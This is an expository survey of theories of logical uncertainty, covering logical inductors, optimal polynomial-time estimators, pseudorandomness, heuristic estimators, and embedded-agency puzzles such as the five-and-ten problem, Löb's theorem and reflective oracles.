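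Requirement 17 comes from the case of Mercury's orbit. A logical inductor gets better at finding patterns in theorems it has already seen, so an old fact can come to support a new idea. But it finds its ideas by going through every polynomial-time program, which explains little about how a physicist invents a theory.

### How long it takes

Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time for the algorithm. They call the running time underspecified because it depends heavily on the order in which the program lists the traders and the fractions it tries as prices. The algorithm is clearly very slow. To test one list of prices for 30 sentences, it may have to compare the pool's gains under 2³⁰ (about a billion) combinations of truth values, and it tests lists until one works. A designer could make the market faster by admitting only traders that run in linear time, but it would then miss more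 patterns.

The speed of learning is a deeper problem than the running time. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no computable function can take any theorem and any distance from 1 and give a day after which the theorem's price stays within that distance. If one could, a program could test whether a sentence has a proof by searching for one while also looking for a day when the price was lower than the function allows for a theorem. If the sentence has no proof, its final price is below 1, so such a day must come. The program would therefore decide, for every sentence, whether Peano arithmetic proves it, which no program can do.

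The criterion also doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day. Someone could reset every price to zero on day 23, and the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit from one day's prices.

The weights in the pool give some idea of how long the mistakes could last. The pool gains less than $1 and can lose at most $2 on its other traders, so trader k with budget b can make at most 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars. The limit is $98,304 for the tenth trader with a budget of $5, and more than 10³⁰⁰ dollars for the thousandth with a budget of $1. If only the thousandth trader detects a pattern, the guarantee allows prices to stay wrong for an extremely long time, though they might improve much sooner.

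For these reasons, Garrabrant and colleagues compare logical induction with Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor rather than with a practical method such as belief propagation. Solomonoff's theory helped inspire practical ways of combining predictors, and they hoped logical induction would do something similar. They suggested choosing a limited subject and a set of very fast traders, then using standard approximation methods to find roughly stable prices. As of 2016, they had not tested this approach.

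### Why coherence has to wait

Under Requirement 13, a reasoner should become more confident of Goldbach's conjecture as it sees more even numbers written as the sum of two primes, and its confidence should approach certainty as the instances it has seen approach all of them. Gaifman proposed a condition of this kind in 1964.

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows how much the condition requires of a coherent reasoner. In the paper's version, the probability that some number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of the numbers up to n has it. Peano arithmetic proves or refutes every claim that a finite calculation can settle, such as "91 is prime", so each of these claims has probability 1 or 0. The condition extends this to claims of the form "some number has property F", where a finite calculation can check F for any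 given number. If a number has F, the probability that one of the numbers up to n has it reaches 1 once n is large enough to include that number. If no number has F, that probability is 0 for every n, so the limit is 0.

The same step then applies to claims with more layers of "every" and "some". At each layer, true claims get probability 1 and false ones get 0, so the reasoner is certain of exactly the true claims of arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define the set of those claims. Therefore, no computer can compute the reasoner's probabilities, even one that may revise its answers forever.

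In 2013 Will Sawin and Demski showed that even with a very weak form of coherence, no computable process can approach beliefs that satisfy both requirement 13 and requirement 6, which forbids certainty without proof. This is why no program can approximate the distribution that Hutter and colleagues proposed.

Logical inductors give up requirement 13. For any given length, they become certain that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction of that length or shorter. But the axioms do not prove that arithmetic has no such proof of any length, so the final probability of that claim stays below 1. A mathematician who is sure that arithmetic is consistent may regard this as a failure of induction, but it lets the reasoner later condition on any claim consistent with the axioms.

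Mercier and colleagues also prove, without assuming Gaifman's condition, that no computable function can assign coherent probabilities to all the sentences of arithmetic. Suppose a program could calculate such probabilities. It could take the sentences in a fixed order and, for the first, calculate the probabilities of the sentence and its negation more and more precisely until one was clearly above zero, and keep that one. For each later sentence, it could choose the sentence or its negation in the same way, so that all the choices so far had a positive probability together. The choices could never contradict each other or the axioms, because a contradiction has probability zero. The program would therefore give consistent answers to every question in arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

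The result appeared ten years after logical induction, but it explains why logical inductors are coherent only in the limit. The prices on any single day are computable by definition, so a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic is incoherent every day. This is easy to see in the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, where only finitely many sentences have a price above zero on each day, so infinitely many theorems have a price of zero. Only the final prices that the daily prices approach are coherent, and no program can calculate them.

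Mercier and colleagues confirm that coherent probabilities of this kind exist. A program can go through the sentences in order and accept each one unless the axioms and the sentences already accepted refute it. The program cannot always determine whether a refutation exists, so it accepts sentences provisionally and revises its answers when it finds one. Its answer for each sentence eventually stops changing. Assigning probability 1 to accepted sentences and 0 to rejected ones is coherent, and taking a weighted average of several such assignments gives probabilities in between.

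They consider such probabilities almost useless, because no one knows at any finite stage how close the current value is to the final one, or even whether it is too high or too low. This objection applies fully to the price of any single sentence in a logical inductor. The theorems about lists partly answer it by guaranteeing that, from some day onwards, the reasoner is right about a whole pattern long before the proofs are available. But they give no way to calculate which day that is.

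Mercier and colleagues finish by looking for a computable probability function that learns logic without already knowing every theorem. They suggest allowing impossible worlds, or requiring only that someone who has learned "A" and "A implies B" can conclude B. They do not discuss logical induction, but its daily prices are a candidate for such a function. The plausible worlds that limit its traders' bets are often impossible, and each new theorem on the list rules out some of them.

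## Complexity theory's account of limited belief

A logical inductor's prices eventually become reasonable, but nobody can calculate when. Complexity theorists instead study how well a program with limited time can answer a family of questions, such as whether a given number is prime, as the questions get longer.

### Knowing how to answer

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) applies this approach to logical omniscience, using an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 is 1,591, because it equals 40² − 3², but far fewer can quickly find the prime factors of 1,591. The two answers contain the same information, so it is hard to decide whether someone who can do only the multiplication knows the factors.

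Aaronson suggests that knowing how to answer questions is more basic than knowing that something is true. Knowing Spanish or the rules of bridge means having a method for answering a large range of questions in a reasonable time. A person can without contradiction have a fast method for multiplying but none for factoring.

A reasoner who can compute f and g can also compute f(g(x)), but Alan Cobham's axioms of 1965 show that combining abilities in this way need not lead to omniscience. The axioms start with simple functions such as addition and multiplication. They allow a reasoner to apply one function to the output of another, and to repeat a function a limited number of times if its results never get longer than its inputs. The functions built this way are exactly those that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. If there is no fast method for factoring large numbers, a reasoner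 can therefore have every ability that follows from the axioms and still be unable to factor them quickly.

Aaronson points out that judging knowledge by families of questions is difficult because every question belongs to many families. "Is 432,150 composite?" belongs to the family "is this large number composite?", which people find hard, and to the family "is this large number ending in 0 composite?", which they find easy. A person knows the answer only if they notice the last digit. Aaronson concludes that complexity theory has solved only a limiting case of the problem of logical omniscience, in which the questions grow without bound.

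This is an account of knowledge, not of degrees of belief. Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* lists a similar idea, algorithmic knowledge, as one of four ways to avoid omniscience; impossible worlds is another. A reasoner also needs some level of confidence in answers it has no time to compute, and cryptographers have formalized that idea.

### Strings that look random

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose the seed has 128 bits and the string has a million. There are 2^128 seeds, so at most 2^128 of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings can appear. The string's entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, is therefore at most 128 bits.

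An observer who knows the program but not the seed starts out with empirical uncertainty. After the observer has read the first thousand bits, typically only one seed fits them, and that seed determines the other 999,000 bits. The remaining uncertainty is therefore logical. A coherent reasoner would predict every remaining bit with certainty, while a limited one could try every seed, but this would take about 10^19 years at a trillion seeds a second.

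The formal definition considers longer and longer seeds. Let s be a random seed of k bits, G(s) the generator's output, and u a truly random string of the same length. G is a pseudorandom generator if, for every polynomial-time test D, the difference

| P(D accepts G(s)) − P(D accepts u) |

shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k², or any other fixed power of 1/k. As Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that this is equivalent to being unpredictable: no efficient program that has read the string so far can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance. One direction is easy to see. If a program guessed the next bit correctly 60% of the time, a test could accept whenever the guess was right. It would accept 60% of the generator's strings and only 50% of random ones.

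So a probability of one half for the next bit expresses more than ignorance, because no reasoner with the same limits can do noticeably better. The same argument covers any efficient use of the bits. For example, if a sorting program that makes random choices ran noticeably slower on the generator's output than on coin tosses, its running time could be used to tell the two apart.

### Randomness and structure

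Ordinary entropy takes no account of how long a calculation takes, so it gives the million-bit string 128 bits at most. Finzi and colleagues propose two measures that do. They consider every program P that can calculate probabilities for some data X, and generate samples of it, within a time limit. Among these they choose the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program's probabilities. For the chosen program, the second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random. The program's length is the epiplexity, which measures how much structure an observer with this time limit can find.

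For example, suppose X is a million independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability 90%. A program that treats the bits as fair coin tosses needs a million bits to record them. A slightly longer program that includes the 90% needs only about 469,000, so the time-bounded entropy is about 469,000 and the epiplexity is the length of that program, which is very short. For the output of a secure generator, Finzi and colleagues proved that the time-bounded entropy is almost the length of the string and the epiplexity is hardly more than a constant, so the string looks almost entirely random to a polynomial-time observer, who can learn almost nothing from it.

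Other computations produce structure as well as apparent randomness. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules determine which cells on a grid are alive at each step. An observer with unlimited time could run the rules, but a limited one may do better by learning the patterns that form and move across the grid, so it can find more structure in the data than the rules contain. Finzi and colleagues proved that epiplexity can grow without limit, assuming that one-way functions (which are easy to compute and hard to reverse) exist. Their proof guarantees only logarithmic growth, which means a constant increase each time the length of the data doubles.

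*Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to models of markets, notes that the epiplexity of a simulator's output can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code. Someone who is uncertain about a known program already has its code, so time-bounded entropy is the more relevant measure for them. However, it is an average over many possible outputs and does not directly give a probability for any particular answer.

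### The best efficient estimate

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, defines such probabilities. The paper opens with a car whose number plate reads 7614829. A friend bets at 10 to 1 that the number is composite, so you win ten dollars if it is prime and lose one if it is not. You cannot test it in your head, but you know that about 6% of numbers of this size are prime. This one is odd, which doubles the chance, and it is not divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies it by 3/2 and 5/4. The result is about 22%, and the bet is worth taking at anything above 9%. (The number is 271 × 28,099, so you lose.)

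To make this precise, let f(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no, and fix a probability distribution over the questions of each size k. A program P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every polynomial-time rival Q,

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k).

The averages are over questions of size k, and the margin ε(k) shrinks towards zero as k grows, at a rate the theory does not specify. If a fraction q of the questions that the program cannot tell apart have the answer yes, an estimate of p has an average squared error of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². This is lowest when p = q, so the program minimizes its error by reporting the actual fraction as its probability.

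The number plate example doesn't quite fit this definition. A polynomial-time program can test whether a number is prime, so an optimal estimator would give the right answer. Kosoy notes that the example needs a tighter limit on computation than polynomial time.

There is a second way to define the best estimate, which is that no efficient program can find a pattern in its errors. For every efficient function S with bounded values, which may use the estimate P(x) as well as the question,

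E[(P(x) − f(x)) · S(x)] ≈ 0.

Suppose the questions are whether random seven-digit numbers are prime, and an estimator gives each a probability of 6.5%, the true overall frequency. Let S be 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones. No even number of this size is prime, so the estimator is 6.5 percentage points too high on half the questions, and the average above is 0.033 instead of zero. Giving 0 to even numbers and 13% to odd ones removes this pattern and lowers the average squared error from 0.061 to 0.057.

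The general argument works the same way. Suppose S lies between −1 and 1, and let c be the average of (P − f) · S. Replacing P with P − tS lowers the squared error by at least 2tc − t². If no rival can beat P by more than ε, then 2tc − t² ≤ ε for every t, and choosing t = √ε gives c ≤ √ε. Kosoy proved that, under mild conditions, an optimal estimator's errors have no detectable pattern beyond a margin of this size. Conversely, an estimator whose errors have no detectable pattern is always optimal.

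Kosoy's simplest example uses a one-way function g that never gives two inputs the same output. Someone picks two random strings of k bits, x and y, and publishes y and g(x). The question is whether the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd. For 1011 and 0110 there is one such position, so the answer is yes. Together, y and g(x) determine the answer, because only one x produces g(x). But no efficient program can guess it noticeably better than chance, so a program that always gives "yes" a probability of one half is an optimal estimator.

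### Which laws of probability survive

Optimal estimators are well calibrated if the questions in a given range of estimates are not too rare. Suppose an estimator assigns a probability between 70% and 80% to a share α of the questions. Under mild conditions, the fraction of those questions whose answer is yes lies between 70% and 80%, give or take √(ε/α). If ε is 0.0001 and α is 4%, this margin is 5 percentage points either way.

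The estimates also combine much as probabilities do. If two properties can never hold together, the sum of their estimates is an optimal estimate that one of them holds. To estimate the probability that a number has property A given that it has property B, one can divide the estimate that it has both by the estimate that it has B, or look directly for the best estimator of A on questions where B holds. The two methods agree up to a small margin if B is not too rare. For both the sum rule and the conditional rule, Kosoy uses estimators that meet the second definition. One can multiply the estimates for two properties to estimate that both hold if learning about one gives no information about the other that an efficient program could use.

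A problem has at most one optimal estimator, apart from differences that become small on average. To see why, suppose P and R are both optimal. Then

E[(P − R)²] = E[(P − f)(P − R)] − E[(R − f)(P − R)],

and both terms on the right are close to zero, because P − R is itself an efficient function and so cannot reveal a pattern in either program's errors.

Uniqueness can hold even when the supposition is impossible. Suppose B is false of a particular number, but this is so hard for efficient programs to detect that the optimal estimate for B stays well above zero. Kosoy proved that the estimate for A given B is then still unique on average, even over numbers for which B is false. Yudkowsky left "visible" contradictions undefined, and this result lets us define them as those an efficient program can detect. The result does not apply to visible contradictions, so it does not help an agent that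 is already certain what it will do.

### When an optimal estimator exists

Kosoy found two general cases in which optimal estimators exist, using a more forgiving margin that averages over the time the estimator may take. In one case, the estimator is given advice, a short string that depends only on the size of the question and the time allowed. An optimal estimator then exists for any problem, because the advice can be the best short program for questions of that size. But finding the advice could take enormous computation, and for some problems no program can find it.

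The other case covers problems where an efficient program can generate random questions together with their answers, or with unbiased estimates of the answers. This is often easier than answering a question someone else has chosen. For example, a program can generate a number with known prime factors by picking primes and multiplying them. The estimator generates many solved examples, tries every sufficiently short program on them, and uses the one with the lowest squared error. It needs no advice beyond what the generator needs.

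Some problems have no optimal estimator without advice. Suppose there is just one question of each size. The rivals include a program that always answers 1 and one that always answers 0, and at every size one of them is exactly right. An optimal estimator must be at least as accurate as both, within its margin, at every size, so it must be almost exactly right on all large questions. If no efficient program can do that, the problem has no optimal estimator.

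The claims about remote digits of pi that logical induction prices at 10% are a problem of this kind, with one claim for each day. If no efficient method can predict the digits, the problem has no optimal estimator without advice. The two theories disagree because an optimal estimator has to compete with its rivals at every size separately, while a trader beats a logical inductor only by making an unlimited profit over all the days together. A trader that always bets on a 7 at a price above 10 cents will lose too often to do that.

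### Predictions that no efficient test refutes

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) applies ideas from pseudorandomness to predictions about the world. Suppose a lender's model gives a borrower a 70% chance of repaying. This loan has only one outcome, so nobody can check the 70% by repeating the case. But we can still check whether the model's predictions as a whole look like a plausible description of what happens.

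*Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) gives the basic definition of outcome indistinguishability. A test receives a random case x and an outcome of 0 or 1. The outcome is either the real one or a simulated one, which is 1 with the predicted probability p(x). The predictor passes if, for every test in a chosen family, the chance that the test accepts differs by at most ε between real and simulated outcomes.

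Suppose half the borrowers live in town, where 80% repay, and half in the country, where 60% do, and the model predicts 70% for everyone. A test that accepts borrowers who live in town and repay will accept 40% of the real cases but only 35% of the simulated ones, so the model fails if ε is below 5 percentage points. A model that predicts 80% and 60% passes this test, even if each borrower's circumstances fully determine whether they will repay.

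This is almost the same condition as Kosoy's. Let f(x) be the true probability for case x, which may be 0 or 1. The difference between the two chances of acceptance is

E[(f(x) − p(x)) · (d(x, 1) − d(x, 0))],

so passing a test means having no error pattern of the form d(x, 1) − d(x, 0). If the test can also see the prediction, it can check calibration, for example by accepting only cases that received 70% and had the outcome 1. Adding a condition on where the borrower lives checks calibration within a group.

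Dwork and colleagues define a series of stricter versions, in which the tests have increasing access to the predictor, up to its code. They show how to build predictors that meet every version, and that the stricter versions require more computation if certain other problems are hard. The definition applies just as well to mathematical questions, with primality in place of repayment. Its main advantage over optimal estimators is that a designer can choose the family of tests, so the predictor need not compete with every polynomial-time program.

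### Presuming independence

The estimate for the number plate came from an argument rather than from a sample of solved problems. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), of the Alignment Research Center, aim to turn such reasoning into a general method. Their principle is to treat two quantities as independent until someone gives a reason not to. They also discuss possible uses of the method in machine learning.

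Probability can be used to estimate how many pairs of primes differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near a million has about a 7.2% chance of being prime. If n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime about 0.52% of the time. But if n is odd, so is n + 2, and accounting for this doubles the estimate to about 1.05%. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to 0.79%, because at least one of the two numbers is a multiple of 3 more often than independence would imply. Making the same correction for larger primes brings it to 0.69%. Adding up the corrected estimates for all the numbers below a million gives about 8,250 pairs, and the true number is 8,169.

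Each step gives a reason to drop one independence assumption and revise the estimate. No step proves that the final estimate is accurate, and none involves testing a sample of pairs. Christiano and colleagues call a program that works like this a heuristic estimator. It takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments, and returns an estimate of the expression's value.

Such arguments can go badly wrong. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recounts a heuristic argument for Fermat's Last Theorem that Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam gave in 1971. In a simple version for fourth powers, there are roughly N³ ways to choose three numbers a, b and c of size about N, and a⁴ + b⁴ − c⁴ can take around N⁴ values. If it behaved like a random number in that range, we would expect about N³/N⁴, or 1/N, solutions among numbers of that size. This expected number halves each time N doubles,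 so large solutions are very unlikely. For cubes, however, the same reasoning gives N³/N³, or about one solution each time N doubles, and so predicts infinitely many solutions when there are none. The simple argument leaves out the algebra of cubes, which gives a reason not to assume independence.

Christiano and colleagues' main open problem in 2022 was to find an estimator that accepts the good arguments without also accepting spurious ones. Later work has proposed more conditions that a heuristic estimator should meet. Neyman studies two for circuits of logic gates: the estimate for a sum should be the sum of the estimates, and the estimator should respect proofs. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, if it expects a further argument to raise its estimate, it should raise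 the estimate now.

This condition resembles both an optimal estimator's lack of patterns in its errors and a logical inductor's trust in its future prices. But a heuristic estimator is meant to work on one expression at a time, without a distribution over questions or an infinite sequence of days. If someone can build one, it would come closer than either of the other theories to describing how a mathematician thinks about a single conjecture.

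### One question at a time

A polynomial-time program can store any finite number of answers, so an optimal estimator can assign any probability to the 87,653rd digit of pi being a 7, as long as its estimates for larger questions are good. Measures of information have a similar weakness. If the data consist of a single fixed digit, a very short program can assign that digit a probability of 1 without calculating anything.

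Aaronson discusses this objection using chess. Perfect play on an n by n board provably takes more than polynomial time in n. On the standard board it might take about 10^60 steps, but that number is a constant, and any constant counts as polynomial. The theory therefore does not explain why someone who knows the rules cannot play perfectly. Aaronson replies that one could raise the same objection against every asymptotic result in complexity theory, and that such results have usually been a good guide in practice.

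Logical induction does no better here at any finite time, since its criterion does not constrain the prices on any single day. Its advantage is that every price converges, even for general claims such as Goldbach's conjecture. An optimal estimator needs a distribution over questions, and it is unclear which distribution such a claim comes from.

The choice of distribution matters for ordinary questions too, since the friend with the number plate might have waited for a number that looked prime. Kosoy showed that an optimal estimator stays optimal for a new distribution if an efficient program can calculate how much more or less weight the new distribution gives each question, but the margin grows as the weight is concentrated on fewer questions. If the new distribution covers only 1% of the original questions, the margin becomes 100 times larger. If it covers a single question among 2^100,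 the margin is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

However, complexity theory can give a guarantee about averages at a finite time, which logical induction cannot. Suppose the estimator that learns from solved examples tries a million programs on a million random questions. A standard statistical result implies that, with probability at least 99%, the program it picks has an average squared error within 0.0062 of the best of the million. The designer can calculate this bound before starting. But a logical inductor doesn't need anyone to choose a distribution or supply solved examples.

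### Hardness that nobody has proved

Many of these results assume that certain problems are hard. Kosoy's example with the answer one half requires one-way functions to exist, as do pseudorandom generators. If P = NP, neither one-way functions nor pseudorandom generators exist, because an efficient program could recover the seed from the string. P versus NP is still open, and even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that one-way functions exist, since they must be hard to reverse on typical inputs. The planted clique problem has the same limitation. In 1994, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found a further obstacle to proving that P ≠ NP. The usual methods for proving that problems need large circuits would also break pseudorandom generators if they were strong enough to separate P from NP.

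Recent events show how uncertain such assumptions can be. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that the time needed to solve satisfiability problems with three terms per clause grows exponentially with the number of variables. Many later results relied on it. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that OpenAI and Anthropic both announced on 26 October 2026 that their models had refuted the hypothesis. OpenAI's algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments, which exact inference in a Bayesian network requires when the network encodes a formula.

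The refutation does not change what any physical reasoner should expect to be able to compute. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store. According to Voss, Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only above 10^10000 variables. The refutation is therefore a clear exception to Aaronson's observation that asymptotic results are usually a good guide in practice. It also does not affect pseudorandom generators, because their definition only requires that breaking them take longer than polynomial time.

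Other conjectures about limits on computation have become theorems. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), Claude and an OpenAI model proved this algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP within four hours of each other on 24 November 2026. AI also proved a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made in 2009. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, it rules out very large quantum speed-ups on most inputs for yes-or-no questions about random bits, when speed is measured by how many bits the computer has to read.

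Confidence that a particular generator is secure is therefore a belief about an unproved mathematical claim. A logical inductor can assign a probability to the sentence "one-way functions exist". An optimal estimator can't easily do so, because the sentence is a single question that doesn't belong to a natural distribution of questions. The main theorems about logical inductors hold whether or not P = NP, and Kosoy's definition and existence results don't depend on hardness assumptions either. If P = NP, the optimal estimators guaranteed by those results would still exist, but their estimates would be close to 0 or 1 for many questions now thought to be hard.

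## The argument that embedded agents needed a new theory

Logical inductors and optimal estimators both give a limited reasoner beliefs about results it has not computed. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an embedded agent needs a theory of this kind and that the standard models are not enough. Their argument builds on Soares and Fallenstein's 2015 report on logical uncertainty and has three premises.

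1. An embedded agent is uncertain about what its own computations, and those of other agents, will output.
2. The standard models have no place for this uncertainty, because they make the agent certain of every consequence of what it believes.
3. A modeller can repair the models, but every repair needs probabilities for results that nobody has computed, and the models do not supply them.
4. A theory of embedded agents therefore needs a theory of rational belief about logical claims.

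The first premise is hard to dispute, since no agent can work out in advance everything that programs as large as itself will do. The second is an old observation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, notes that Good called estimates made in limited time "dynamic probabilities", and that they cannot obey the standard axioms. But the second premise holds only if the variables have their usual meaning. A POMDP can treat an uncomputed digit of pi as a hidden state, though someone then has to choose its probability. The argument therefore depends mainly on the third premise.

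Demski and Garrabrant argue that a reasoner's beliefs can swing back and forth forever if it starts with arbitrary computable probabilities for mathematical claims and applies Bayes' theorem whenever someone proves something. No computable probabilities are consistent with all the theorems of arithmetic, so the reasoner starts without a single correct hypothesis. They allow an exception for a modeller who restricts the subject and chooses a sensible prior. This large exception covers the error bars of probabilistic numerics and the networks that predict a solver's running time. The argument is strongest for an agent that cannot restrict the subject in advance, because it may have to reason about any program, including its own.

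### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants only money. It knows its own code and the code of its world, which pays whatever the agent takes. Before choosing, it spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form

"if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y",

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. It seems that no such proof could exist, but Demski and Garrabrant show that with enough time to search, the agent always takes the five.

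Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". The argument has five steps.

1. Suppose P has a proof that is short enough for the agent to find. The agent finds it and takes the five, since 5 is greater than 0.
2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of P is true. It does not take the ten, so the second half is also true, because an "if" statement with a false condition always is.
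3. So if P has a proof, P is true. Steps 1 and 2 use only the code of the agent and its world, so Peano arithmetic can prove this.
4. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if arithmetic proves "if P has a proof, then P", it also proves P.
5. So P has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the five.

Löb's theorem has a short proof. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then P", and suppose L has a proof. Arithmetic can then also prove that L has a proof, and the two together give a proof of P. We are assuming that a proof of P makes P true. So if L has a proof, then P, which is L. This reasoning proves L, so L has a proof, and P follows.

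The agent's search is limited, so step 4 needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives one, based on work by Andrew Critch. Suppose arithmetic proves, for every large enough k, that a certain statement about k is true if it has a proof of length at most k. Then once k passes some threshold, the statement has a proof of length at most k. An agent that searches only short proofs may therefore take the ten, while one that also searches longer proofs takes the five.

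The proof of P in arithmetic contains no mistake, because P is true. The agent goes wrong by using P to choose, since the claim about the ten is true only because the agent does not take it. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious.

They admit that they cheated slightly by making the ten the default. If the agent instead looked for the shortest proofs first and acted on whatever it found, it would take the ten, because a very short proof shows that each bill is worth its face value. But if the same payoffs came from a long and complicated calculation, a proof that derives them would have to work through that calculation. The agent might then find a spurious proof first, because a spurious proof could skip the calculation.

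An agent that uses conditional probabilities has a similar problem. If it is certain that it will take the five, taking the ten has probability zero, so calculating what it would get by taking the ten means dividing zero by zero.

### Why a little uncertainty is not enough

Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find the spurious proof for that case. They are replying to the suggestion that an agent could always give the other action a small probability, because no real agent can be certain that its hardware will work.

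Giving an action a small probability makes the calculation possible but doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. In a version of their example, a robot chooses between two paths. The left path is worth 5, and the right path is worth 10 to a working robot and nothing to a damaged one. The robot goes right only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits, which happens one time in a million. Given that it goes right, the robot is damaged, so it values the right path at zero. It therefore keeps going left and never finds out that the right path is better.

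The robot could learn this by occasionally going right, at times it cannot predict. But an action can have different consequences when an agent takes it at random than when it takes it as a regular policy. Suppose a security company can read the code of an applicant that sometimes acts at random. The company may be unable to foresee a rare random theft, or may not think it worth punishing, so the applicant learns that stealing is worthwhile. If the applicant stole regularly, the company would see this in its code and refuse to hire it.

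Logical uncertainty doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem either, because an agent that is not logically omniscient can still work out what it is going to do. In a logical inductor's market, a bet on what would happen if the agent took the ten is settled only when the agent takes it. If it almost never does, a trader with accurate beliefs about the ten earns almost nothing from them. The problem is therefore good evidence that the standard theory fails for embedded agents, but it mainly shows that they need a better account of actions they will not take.

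### Programs that predict each other

Self-reference can also make accurate beliefs impossible, however long the agent thinks. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who has to map the final route of a road that is still under construction. The builders will look at the map and deliberately build the road differently, so no map can be accurate.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, turn this into a choice between a sure 50 cents and an offer that pays a dollar if the agent's own program chooses the 50 cents in this very problem, and nothing otherwise. No agent can be logically omniscient, never act at random, and always take the better option here. If it takes the 50 cents, the offer is worth a dollar, and if it takes the offer, the offer is worth nothing. Omniscience is therefore contradictory in this case as well as unrealistic, which strengthens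 the second premise.

An agent also has to form beliefs about its own later reasoning. Someone who drives to a new city plans the route but not every step, and trusts their later self to work out the rest. A logically omniscient agent cannot have this kind of trust, because if it knows that it will act rationally later, it already knows what it will do. Löb's theorem also implies that if arithmetic could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove that 0 = 1. A reasoner therefore cannot base trust in its later self on a proof that its own methods are sound. Logical inductors come to trust their later prices, though only approximately.

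Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes a prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. If a proof that both cooperate existed, both would find it and cooperate. This implication is itself provable in arithmetic, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. If arithmetic proves only true statements about the programs, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Critch showed that two copies of a FairBot with a limited proof search also cooperate if the limit is high enough. Levine lists how high it must be as an open problem.

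FairBot treats a claim it has not proved the same way as a false one. Levine points out that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need degrees of confidence about what the program will do before any proof is available, and gives logical induction as one way to provide them.

Suppose two programs can each join a project or work alone. If both join, each gets 3. A program that works alone gets 1, and one that joins by itself gets nothing. An agent should join if it thinks the other program is more than one third likely to join, so 60% confidence is enough, even without a proof. A logical inductor can revise this 60% while the search for a proof continues. But the logical induction criterion does not guarantee that the inductor's probability for one claim about one opponent will be reasonable by the time the agent has to act.

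Levine also describes a method that needs no probabilities for logical claims. Each program simulates the other and responds to the result, but with some small probability it acts without simulating. If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 levels on average. When an agent has enough compute to run its opponent's code this way, the third premise is much weaker.

### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

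Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, let programs predict each other without an infinite regress. An oracle is an imaginary device that can answer questions no ordinary program can. A program asks it whether the probability that some program produces a given output is above p, and the program being asked about may also use the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

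Letting the oracle answer randomly prevents the contradictions. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that queries the oracle about which of two outputs it is more likely to produce, and then produces the other one. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program produces each output half the time, and the rules allow a random answer in that case.

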